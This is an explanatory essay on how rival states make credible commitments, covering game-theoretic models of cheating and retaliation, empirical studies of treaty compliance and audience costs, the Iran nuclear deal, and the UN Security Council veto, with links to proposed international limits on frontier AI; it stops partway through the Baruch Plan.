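# Credible commitments between rival states, from the Security Council veto to proposed AI bodies

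## Why a promise between rival states is hard to believe

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still serve the promiser when the time comes. Two firms in a well-ordered country can make such promises by signing a contract, because each knows that a court can hold the other to it. Rival states have no court above them, so when two of them agree to limit weapons or leave a neighbour alone, each has to ask why the other would keep its word when breaking it would be to its advantage. Since 1945 governments have tried several solutions, including treaties, votes in the United Nations Security Council, inspection, automatic penalties and retaliation. People who now propose international limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, have to choose from much the same options.

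Rival states face what political scientists call a commitment problem when both would gain from a deal but at least one cannot assure the other that it will keep its word. James Fearon (1995) used this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to explain why states fight at all. War is destructive, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both governments prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each exaggerates its own strength and resolve. But even if they both see the settlement and understand each other's motives perfectly, they may turn it down because one of them would later have reason to break it.

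Scholars use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority that can enforce agreements between states. Fearon criticized earlier writers for ending their explanation there. The lack of an enforcer matters only if a state wants to break the agreement. Agreements break down because states' interests and power both change after they sign.

A state's interests change when its government changes. Patell and Guest (2026) call this difficulty "type shift" in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its future AI systems. A president may sincerely promise not to exploit an advantage, but the next president may want different things, and so may the same president after a few years of overwhelming power.

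A shift in power can lead to war even when a treaty would leave both states better off. Suppose two states divide a stake worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so that an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7, but from next year on with probability only 0.3. Fighting would lose it 2 whether or not it won, so a war now is worth 7 − 2 = 5. A war next year would be worth only 3 − 2 = 1, so the rising state could then keep the peace by offering just 0.1 a year. Even if the rising state gives up the whole of this year's stake, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the declining state attacks. A permanent 60–40 split would have given the declining state 6 and the rising state 4, and the rising state could expect at most 3 from a war now. The rising state would therefore sign such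 a treaty, but the declining state can't rely on it, because a year later its rival would have no reason to honour it.

In Fearon's general version, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1−δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight it puts on next year relative to this one. The declining state fears a future attack less than it fears the peace it will have to accept. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed that a stronger Russia would keep the promise. Fearon claims that this made Berlin much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) attributed preventive wars, surprise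 attacks and quarrels over assets that themselves confer power, such as the Golan Heights, to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling had set out the general requirement decades earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining*, where he was writing about threats. If carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener too, the threat is worthless unless he can arrange his incentives so that he would want to carry it out when the time came. Promises have to pass the same test. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself," a line he quoted again in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*.

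Schelling listed ways to make a commitment believable. One can sign a contract with a third party, hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying it out, or station a small force where it cannot escape. One can also stake one's reputation with the adversary, if the two expect to keep dealing with each other. Rival states can seldom use the devices that need a reliable outsider, so they rely mostly on self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps because it expects to lose more from the others' response to a breach than it would gain from the breach.

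An agreement between rival states depends on whether somebody will see a breach, whether anyone will respond, and whether the response will hurt enough to deter one. Excellent satellites do nothing for a treaty if its members never act on the pictures, and even a severe penalty does little against a breach that nobody can find.

### A model of cheating and retaliation

A simple repeated game combines the three questions in one formula. In each period a state gets R if both sides comply, T if it cheats unnoticed, and P once the other side has retaliated and cooperation has broken down, with T > R > P. A payoff one period ahead is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ lies between 0 and 1. δ can be low because a leader is impatient, because the government may fall, or because events may soon make the agreement irrelevant.

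Let the detection lag, the time between the start of a breach and the other side's response, be L periods. Complying for ever is worth R/(1−δ). Cheating brings T for L periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1−δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1−δ). Setting the first at least equal to the second and rearranging gives the condition for compliance:

δ^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, the agreement holds with a lag of six periods but fails with a lag of seven. The total value of complying is 30, compared with 28.7 for cheating with a six-period lag and 30.9 with a seven-period lag. Both differences are small, so a modest error about how fast the other side will react can change the decision.

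Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for continuous time. The lag in his model includes the time taken both to detect a breach and to respond to it, which matters for the design of institutions. If inspectors find a violation in one month but it takes another five to agree on a response, the cheating state has as much time as it would if the search took six months and the response were immediate.

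The condition also assumes that the injured side will retaliate. Fearon ensures this by setting below P a fourth payoff, the one for complying while the other side cheats. A state that knows it is being cheated then does better to stop complying too. Where this is not so, for example because retaliation would hurt the injured state more than the breach does, the threat fails Schelling's test. Fearon also assumes that cooperation, once broken, never resumes. He chose this for convenience and reports that no substantive result depends critically on it, though a shorter punishment would hurt less.

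Inspectors rarely work to a fixed timetable. Suppose instead that each period of cheating carries a probability q of discovery, and that punishment begins in the period after discovery. One period of cheating gains T−R. Against that stands a chance q of losing R−P in every later period, worth δ(R−P)/(1−δ) today. Compliance pays if

q ≥ (1−δ)(T−R) / (δ(R−P))

With the same numbers, q must be at least 0.2/1.8, or about 11 per cent. A cheat who faces those odds will get away with it for nine periods on average, longer than the six that a fixed lag allows. The odds still deter cheating because the cheat may be caught early, and early losses count for more than late ones. The formula ignores false alarms, which in practice limit how sensitive an inspection system can be without punishing the innocent.

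| Case | Longest tolerable lag (periods) | Lowest tolerable chance of detection per period |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9 | 6 | 11% |
| More patient state (δ = 0.95) | 13 | 5% |
| Less patient state (δ = 0.8) | 3 | 25% |
| Larger gain from cheating (T = 9) | 2 | 33% |
| Harsher punishment (P = −5) | 15 | 3% |
| Worse terms for this state (R = 2) | 2 | 33% |

Harsher punishment gives inspectors more time to catch violations, at least in theory, but unequal terms leave them less. If negotiators move from an even split of 3 and 3 to one of 4 and 2, the favoured state will tolerate a detection lag of 13 periods. The other state is now much more tempted to leave, however, so the treaty can survive a lag of only two. Fearon draws the same conclusion from his own formula, and adds that a powerful state is especially unwilling to abide by a deal tilted against it because it loses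 little when cooperation fails.

### When the advantage lasts

We have assumed so far that retaliation can always take back the advantage a state gains by cheating. That is roughly right for tariffs but may be badly wrong for weapons.

Suppose that k periods of undisturbed cheating win a lasting advantage, worth A per period from then on whatever the other side does, with A > R. A state that cheats for that long without interruption receives [T(1−δ^k) + Aδ^k]/(1−δ). Both T and A are larger than R, so this beats compliance for every value of δ. The other side must therefore detect the cheating and respond before the k periods end. With k = 4 and A = 4, cheating is worth 43.4 and compliance 30 when δ = 0.9. When δ = 0.99, they are worth 404 and 300. Patience sustained the ordinary agreement, but here it adds to the temptation to cheat, because a patient state places more value on the lasting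 advantage.

Random inspection does not solve the problem. In the ordinary game, a patient enough state will comply even if the chance of detection is tiny. Here, with k = 4 and A = 4, the chance of detection must be about 21 per cent per period at δ = 0.9, and at least about 13 per cent however patient the state is. If the lasting prize is 21 instead of 4, that minimum rises above 50 per cent.

Fearon's 1995 article gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, the threat of retaliation deters neither of them, because the victim would be dead. Fearon argued similarly in 1998 that a faction in a civil war that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state may leave its opponents too weak to punish it.

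It is unclear whether AI belongs in this class. Some writers expect that a country with a large enough lead could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it not at all clear that this is possible, since it would require, among other things, blunting a nuclear-armed rival's retaliation. They worry more about what rival governments believe. A government that expects to lose its power to punish will discount any promise that rests on future punishment, and it may act early. But a rival needs much less reassurance if it doubts that the advantage is attainable, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival than if it is sure of all three.

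Rival states can partly solve this problem if they can divide a dangerous transfer into pieces small enough that neither has to trust the other with very much. Fearon found that bargaining over strategic territory leads to war only under restrictive conditions, in which even the smallest feasible transfer causes a sudden jump in one side's military prospects. A rising state can also give away or limit some of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation". Neither remedy helps if one secret project can produce the whole advantage at once.

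### Why patience makes bargaining harder

A longer time horizon makes most agreements easier to enforce. The 1998 article mainly argues that this does not necessarily make agreements more likely, contrary to what earlier theorists of cooperation concluded. Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one, and there are nearly always several possible agreements that the two sides rank differently.

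Fearon models the choice as a war of attrition. Two deals are available and each state prefers a different one. Both lose while they hold out, and the first to give in gets the deal it likes less. A patient state gives more weight to the many years of better terms it could win and minds a year's delay less, so it holds out longer. In Fearon's example, the winner's deal is 20 per cent better than the loser's and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. If the two states do not settle at once, they wait a year on average. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, the average wait is ten years.

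Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. Inspection was difficult in the 1950s, but he argues that disagreement over terms was the bigger obstacle. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that Washington should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. His reasoning suggests that he expected the Soviet Union to tire first, but the evidence is not conclusive. Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon uses, thought that most American officials simply preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceive of getting. The theory is also unsettled. When the parties can propose any compromise, some bargaining models predict long delays and others predict immediate settlement. There is better support for the claim that patience can lengthen a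 standoff than for any claim about how often it does.

States seldom negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. The treaties that exist are therefore a biased sample, with more treaties on problems where monitoring looked manageable. A high compliance rate among them is little evidence that states would comply with the kinds of agreement they never tried to write.

### What the model leaves out

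The formulas assume that each government knows the payoffs and agrees on what counts as cheating. Real governments misread each other, and if permanent retaliation follows a mistaken accusation, both sides lose an agreement that neither had broken. Leaders also do not always learn from a rival's behaviour as a rational player would. Fearon observed in 1995 that an opponent's firmness in a crisis ought to make a government less confident of winning a war. He knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned that way, although they often revised their view of the opponent's willingness to fight.

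Each state in the model also acts as a single person. Real governments contain ministries, armed services and parties with their own values of T, R and P, and the faction that gains from a breach may not be the one that suffers the retaliation. Powell shows that power shifting between domestic factions can produce a war that unified states would have avoided. Domestic politics can also help a treaty if a leader would suffer politically at home for breaking a public promise. Political scientists call this an audience cost, and it amounts to a lower T.

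When more than two parties negotiate, holding out for better terms is riskier because the others may go ahead alone. France and Germany raised that prospect against Britain in the 1980s, when negotiations stalled over the Single European Act, a treaty to complete the European Community's internal market. But having more parties also makes punishment for cheating less certain. Retaliating also hurts the state that does it, so each injured party has a reason to wait for another to go first, and the cheat has good reason to offer one of them a separate deal.

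## Whether treaties bind, and whether the type of regime matters

International lawyers often say that nearly all states keep nearly all of their obligations nearly all of the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, trace the claim to the American scholar Louis Henkin. They know of nobody who has produced evidence for it, and they doubt that anyone could. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it isn't clear how a statistician should score that record. They think the rival claim, that states break their word whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test. So they treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption that helps people who draft and run treaties.

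Chayes and Chayes think the assumption plausible partly because officials are busy. Governments don't recalculate the merits of a settled policy every year, so once a treaty exists, following it becomes routine and anyone who proposes a breach has to win a hard argument. States also choose their treaties, usually after long bargaining among their own ministries and with other governments, so the result tends to suit them. Finally, a breach provokes more anger than the same act would if no treaty forbade it. For example, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences. A new Soviet defence system would have led Washington to make some countermove even without the treaty, but building one in breach of the treaty would have put cooperation of every kind at risk.

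If states mostly mean to comply, most breaches should have fairly innocent causes. Chayes and Chayes blame vague wording, governments too weak to carry out what they signed, and economic or social changes beyond anyone's control. They favor consultation, technical help and transparency over penalties, which take a lot of effort to organize and fall mainly on weak countries. They also believe that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces the cheater's expected gain. In the repeated game, this is true only if the other states act on what they discover.

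### Easy music

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance with treaties is generally high, but disputed what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments can likewise agree to treaties that are easy to comply with. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Chayes and Chayes mention an example in a footnote. The members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that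 the whale population crashed.

In a small model of a tariff treaty, deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement, and each discounts the future by about 5 per cent a period. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if a violation brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it gained by cheating, though it need not match the harm to the victim.

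Cold War arms control fits this account fairly well. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the second would have let the two sides' nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues make a similar argument about the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. Cooperation did deepen over the years in trade and European integration, and in those cases governments also strengthened the penalties and the courts.

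The treaties of the late Cold War are harder to reconcile with this theory. One abolished a whole class of missiles and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, yet neither contained formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system whose behaviour would serve as the baseline no longer existed. That answer is weak for the missile treaty, which the two governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A better answer is that each side could have rebuilt its missiles, since their theory counts any credible retaliation as enforcement. But if an unspoken threat to rearm is enough, it is difficult to find a treaty without enforcement, and so difficult to prove the theory wrong.

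Downs and colleagues' best evidence that vague terms and lack of capacity don't explain all treaty violations comes from the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the major navies from 1923. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent over its announced size. The treaty left some terms undefined, such as "naval base", but a vague definition doesn't explain a ship that is a fifth too heavy, and a state that lacks capacity builds fewer ships. The historian Robert Kaufman, their source, found that the United States missed most of the Japanese violations and that domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

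### What a signature adds

One way to test whether a treaty changes behaviour is to compare states that have made a promise with similar states that have not. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) allows something close to this comparison. Article VIII of its founding treaty obliges members that accept it to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current transactions. A member can delay acceptance indefinitely but can never withdraw it. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting and very rarely punishes violations.

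Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, analysed yearly records for 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments about 26 per cent of the time, and the others about 76 per cent. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the two groups, so Simmons used a logistic regression to control for trade shocks, growth, currency reserves, the balance of payments, IMF loans and the time since a country last imposed restrictions. For two countries alike in these respects, she estimated the probability of restrictions at 87 per cent without the commitment and 69 per cent with it. The effect peaked at 27 percentage points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

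Simmons thinks markets enforce these commitments. A government that has bound itself in law has more to lose with investors and traders if it breaks the commitment. Neighbours' behaviour also matters a great deal, since investors learn little from one country's violation when the whole region is doing the same. She did not check whether the IMF's board had temporarily approved particular restrictions, so some of the violations she counted may have been lawful.

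von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data and looked at the years before acceptance. About four years ahead of it, the share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall, from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. IMF staff normally urged a country to sign only after it had liberalized. A government that has been converted to open markets may therefore drop its restrictions and sign for the same reason, and no statistic records the conversion.

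Von Stein's model is designed to measure this hidden influence. A country signs when wγ + μ > 0, where w stands for its measured characteristics, γ for their weights, and μ for everything unmeasured that inclines it to sign. It restricts payments when xβ + ε > 0, where x and β are the corresponding characteristics and weights, and ε covers the unmeasured reasons for restricting. She estimated this second equation separately for signatories and non-signatories. If μ and ε are negatively correlated, the governments most willing to sign are also the least likely to restrict payments in any case, and an ordinary regression wrongly attributes their restraint to the treaty. She estimated the correlation at −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the second figure could be due to chance. After accounting for this correlation, she found that signing reduced the probability of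 restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year of liberalization and had almost no effect afterwards. She attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect in the ordinary regression to selection. In her interpretation, Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because preparing to sign is burdensome enough to deter governments that don't intend to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Usually, only a government that intends to comply will make a demanding promise, but it may later face temptations it had not foreseen. It may also bring its policies into line beforehand because it knows the promise will bind, in which case the early improvement is an effect of the treaty. They also found that one of von Stein's variables, which marks the years after signature, perfectly predicts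 that a country has signed, so a model of her type cannot produce valid estimates. Setting that problem aside, they ran her model once with the hidden correlation fixed at zero and once without that restriction.

| Years since last restriction | Effect of signing, no hidden selection (points) | Effect of signing, hidden selection allowed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 (9.5 to 18.3) | 9.8 (5.9 to 14.2) |
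| 1 | 16.4 (2.6 to 30.8) | 12.9 (−3.5 to 28.5) |
| 2 | 2.3 (−4.2 to 9.3) | 1.2 (−5.7 to 8.8) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. Correcting for selection removes only about four points in the first two rows. In the third row the effect is gone in both columns, so selection cannot explain why von Stein's estimate fades so much sooner than Simmons's. Most of the difference comes from how the two models treat the passage of time. Simmons and Hopkins then matched signatories with similar non-signatories and found effects close to the original ones. But matching can pair countries only on what the data record, and the dispute is about motives that the data don't capture.

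Signing a treaty probably did help some governments keep to a difficult reform in its early years, but it is risky to assume the same of rival states. A trader who dislikes a government's currency rules can take business elsewhere without asking anyone. When a state secretly builds weapons, no outsider reacts automatically like this, and the victim has to organize the response itself.

### Promises made in front of voters

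Many scholars expect democracies to keep their promises better than other states. Simmons tested this on countries that had accepted Article VIII, using data from 1982 to 1995. She found that democracy made practically no difference, while the rule of law, which often accompanies it, seemed to make a large one. She measured the rule of law with a six-point score that a political risk firm sells to investors, and a move from 2.3 to 5.7 on that scale lowered the probability of a violation by 45 percentage points.

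The best-known argument that democracies make more credible commitments was first made about threats. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) describes a crisis in which two leaders escalate in public and either can back down at any moment. The longer a leader waits, the more retreating would hurt him at home. A bluffer would not run that risk for long, so a leader who faces a demanding public can prove his resolve with less escalation. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders are generally in this position. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999) applied the idea to agreements. Elected leaders suffer more at home for breaking their word, so partners have more reason to trust them, but they also find it harder to stay in office after a deal that turns out badly.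 Leeds found that a democracy and an autocracy cooperated less readily than two democracies or two autocracies.

For audience costs to support a treaty, voters must learn of a breach, object to it, and be able to punish the leader responsible. A free press and an opposition party help voters learn of a breach. Foreign governments must also expect voters to find out and punish the leader, or the promise will not reassure them.

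A fairly small penalty at home can be enough to sustain an ordinary agreement. In the earlier example with a detection lag of seven periods, cheating was worth 30.9 and compliance 30. Compliance becomes the better choice if the leader also expects to lose 1.9 at home on the day the breach comes to light, which is less than the 3 the state gets for one period of compliance. In the example where four periods of cheating win a permanent lead, the loss at home would have to be about 20.5, or nearly seven periods' reward, and it would have to fall on a leader who had just won that lead for his country.

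Michael Tomz (2007) looked for audience costs directly in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He asked 1,127 American adults to read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other he threatened to push the invaders back by force and then sent no troops. Because Tomz assigned the versions at random, differences in opinion should come from the empty threat. About 49 per cent disapproved of the president who made the threat, compared with 33 per cent for the one who stayed out from the start. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and among politically active people.

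Only some of the 16 points reflect a dislike of leaders breaking their word. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) pointed out that some people object to the threat itself, and found that experiments of this design overstate how much the public cares about consistency. The president in Tomz's experiment also failed to stand up to an aggressor. Voters see a leader who breaks a promise of restraint towards an adversary quite differently, particularly if the country gains by it. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for that. They add that, to deter a breach, the penalty would have to exceed whatever an aggressive administration hoped to gain from an overwhelming lead in AI, which is the difficulty in the second numerical example.

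Historical crises have given the theory less support than surveys have. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs had much effect. Leaders usually avoid committing themselves clearly, because they want room to retreat. Voters care more about whether a policy is sound than about whether it matches an earlier speech. And the authoritarian governments being threatened didn't seem to reason about democratic politics as the theory predicts. This last finding is the biggest problem for a treaty with a one-party state, because an audience cost cannot reassure a government that doesn't notice it.

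Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that a dictator can also make believable threats if the elite around him can coordinate against him and would object to his backing down, and if other states can see that the elite has this power. Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and his handling of Cuba was among their complaints. Weeks studied whether states resisted the threats made against them and found that they did not resist threats from most autocracies, including single-party regimes, significantly more often than threats from democracies. They resisted threats from personal dictatorships, where nobody can safely move against the leader, more often. Her evidence, like Fearon's theory, concerns threats, so it removes a reason for trusting democracies more but doesn't show that one-party states honour treaties.

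### When the government changes

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama made the deal as a political commitment and did not ask the Senate to ratify it. In an open letter that March, forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement. Donald Trump campaigned against the deal, and on 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving and would restore its sanctions. By then the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits.

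Audience costs did not stop Trump from leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Obama had made the commitment, so voters could not punish Trump for breaking his own word. Trump had told his supporters that he would get rid of the deal, and if anything, keeping it would have hurt him politically. The wider public had no firm view. In a CNN poll a few days before the announcement, 63 per cent said the country should not withdraw, while a Pew survey from about the same time found that more people disapproved of the agreement than approved of it.

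Other governments could not make up for the American departure. European leaders wanted to preserve the deal, but many European companies left Iran because they feared American penalties. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year and began to exceed them in mid-2019. (United Nations sanctions returned only in 2025, by a separate procedure.) When the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that a later president would not withdraw. American officials replied that no president could give one.

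Ratification would have made withdrawal more awkward, though American presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved. The stronger objection to generalizing from the Iran deal is that it is only one case, and it was unusually partisan from the start. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) found a similar pattern in lower-profile commitments to open capital markets. A country's likelihood of complying changed when its executive moved to the left or right. But a 2009 study of military alliances by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that a new leader with a different base of support made a broken alliance more likely chiefly in non-democracies. Democratic institutions seemed to make the commitment more stable. The Iran deal had little of that protection, because it had no broad coalition behind it, few American businesses profited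 from it, and the other party was an adversary.

### China, and promises between unlike regimes

The Sino-British Joint Declaration suggests that a state's commitments can weaken even without a change of ruling party like the one Iran faced in Washington. In that 1984 treaty China, ruled by the same party since 1949, promised to leave Hong Kong's system unchanged for fifty years after the 1997 handover. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document without practical significance, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. Britain declared China in breach, which China denies. China had become far stronger since signing the treaty, and Britain had little with which to retaliate.

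In a trade deal of January 2020, China promised the United States, which could retaliate if the promise was broken, that it would buy an extra 200 billion dollars' worth of American exports over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that China bought less than 60 per cent of the total it had committed to. The pandemic disrupted trade and the targets were ambitious, so the shortfall is poor evidence of bad faith. China's conduct under Article VIII is even less informative. Simmons lists China among 46 recent signatories that had restrictions in force between 1995 and 1997, but the list also includes democracies such as India and Poland.

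Survey experiments suggest that Chinese leaders face something like an audience cost. For *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) asked Chinese citizens about territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. Yet they approved of vague tough talk even if nothing came of it, and officials could soften disappointment by promising success later. Such a public may hold its leaders to a threat, but it gives them little reason to honor a concession to the United States.

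The party elite is the more important audience, but Weeks's conditions have become harder to meet there. China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping has much more personal authority than his recent predecessors had. His colleagues may still be able to punish him for a reckless breach, but foreign governments can't see whether they would, so those governments have no reason to rely on that possibility when he makes a promise.

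Beijing also has difficulty reading Washington. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. If that view is common, Beijing will doubt an American president's promise of restraint in AI whenever an American company makes rapid progress, even if the government has kept its word.

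Very little of this research tests how often a democracy and a one-party state keep burdensome security promises to each other. The closest evidence concerns currency rules, alliances and threats. It does not justify treating an American promise as safer than a Chinese one because Americans vote, or a Chinese promise as safer because the Communist Party stays in office. Outsiders can usually detect a change in American policy sooner than one in Chinese policy, because Congress, courts and newspapers argue about American policy in public. In China the same leadership may still be in office twenty years later to answer for a promise, but foreigners will know less about its intentions. Either government would be prudent to sign only agreements it could tolerate the other abandoning, unless it could detect a breach early and punish it.

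## The Security Council veto and the Cold War record

Two governments that distrust each other could in principle ask a third party to punish whichever one cheats. In 1945 the victors of the Second World War gave the United Nations Security Council a job of this kind, and more legal power to do it than any international body had held before. They also made sure it could not use this power against China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom or the United States without that country's consent.

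### How the Council decides

Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can only make recommendations about peace and security. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. To use them, it must first find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then require all members to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with the offender. If it considers these measures inadequate, it can turn to military force.

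The founders expected member states to make troops available to the Council through special agreements. In 1946 and 1947 the permanent members' officers could not agree on the size of these forces or where to base them, and no state has ever signed such an agreement. The Council therefore relies on states to volunteer troops for any war it authorizes.

A decision needs nine votes from the fifteen members (before 1966, seven from eleven). On everything except procedure, Article 27 also requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each of them a veto. A permanent member can't keep its own conduct off the agenda, because the agenda is a procedural matter, but it can stop the Council from acting on that conduct. The Soviet Union sometimes stretched the rule with what the UK Government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council 1946-2015* (2015)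 calls a "double veto". In May 1948, when an inquiry was proposed after the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union vetoed a ruling that the proposal was procedural, and then vetoed the inquiry.

Article 27, read literally, requires every permanent member to vote yes. But the Council has not treated abstention as a veto since its first years, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. Absence doesn't block a decision either. A government can therefore abstain when it will tolerate a measure but doesn't want to endorse it, as China did in November 1990 when the Council authorized force against Iraq.

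The Charter also requires parties to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on non-binding proposals for peaceful settlement. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions or military action against itself. Members rarely abstain even when the rule applies. Russia voted against the February 2022 draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, and the Council recorded its vote as a valid veto.

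A permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and closed the UN mission there. Russia then offered its own draft to extend the mission, and only three members voted for it. Arab News ran the headline *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions*, but the United States didn't veto the Russian draft, which had too few votes to pass.

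A count of vetoes also misses drafts that sponsors dropped because they expected a veto, and opposition that permanent members express in private. In November 2026, Britain, France and China reportedly voted against the United Arab Emirates' candidate for secretary-general in an informal ballot, according to Azernews' *UK, France and China oppose UAE's Lana Nusseibeh for UN secretary-general*. Neither Britain nor France has cast a public veto since 1989.

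### Why the great powers insisted on it

The UN's founders wanted to avoid repeating the League of Nations, founded in 1920. Nearly every decision of the League's council needed unanimity, so small members could block action as easily as large ones. The great powers also had little reason to stay. The United States never joined. In 1933, Japan withdrew after the League's assembly condemned its seizure of Manchuria, and Germany left too. League members imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935 but exempted oil. Italy conquered the country anyway and left the League in 1937. After the League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, Britain and France were the only great powers left.

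In the 1944 negotiations, Soviet diplomats wanted a veto broad enough to stop the Council from even discussing a subject. The British thought that no state should vote on its own disputes. According to the United Nations, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the voting procedure at Yalta in February 1945. Smaller states attacked the compromise at the San Francisco conference that spring. Australia's proposal to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the Charter in front of the delegates and told them they would be doing the same if they defeated the veto. He was also thinking of his fellow senators. President Truman later wrote that the Senate would have rejected any arrangement without a veto.

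In a joint statement in June 1945, the sponsoring governments explained why they wanted the veto. Even a modest step, such as opening an investigation, could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement, and they wanted to be able to stop it at the beginning. None of them would promise to fight whenever a majority voted for war, or to submit if the majority voted for war against it. Others would have had little reason to believe such a promise, because a great power that lost a vote on something vital would have refused to comply, and the rest could have forced it to comply only by fighting a world war. The five permanent members also protected the veto from later majorities, since no amendment to the Charter takes effect until all of them have ratified it.

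### The Baruch Plan

Within a year the United States proposed an exception to the veto for atomic energy. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Council's members and Canada. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, oversaw preparation of the US position. A board of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work.

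The consultants doubted that inspectors could ever police atomic plants in national hands. Much of the same material and equipment serves both power stations and bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the owners intended. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized those on its own soil, the others would know at once and would have time to respond before it could build many weapons. The report did not specify a penalty.

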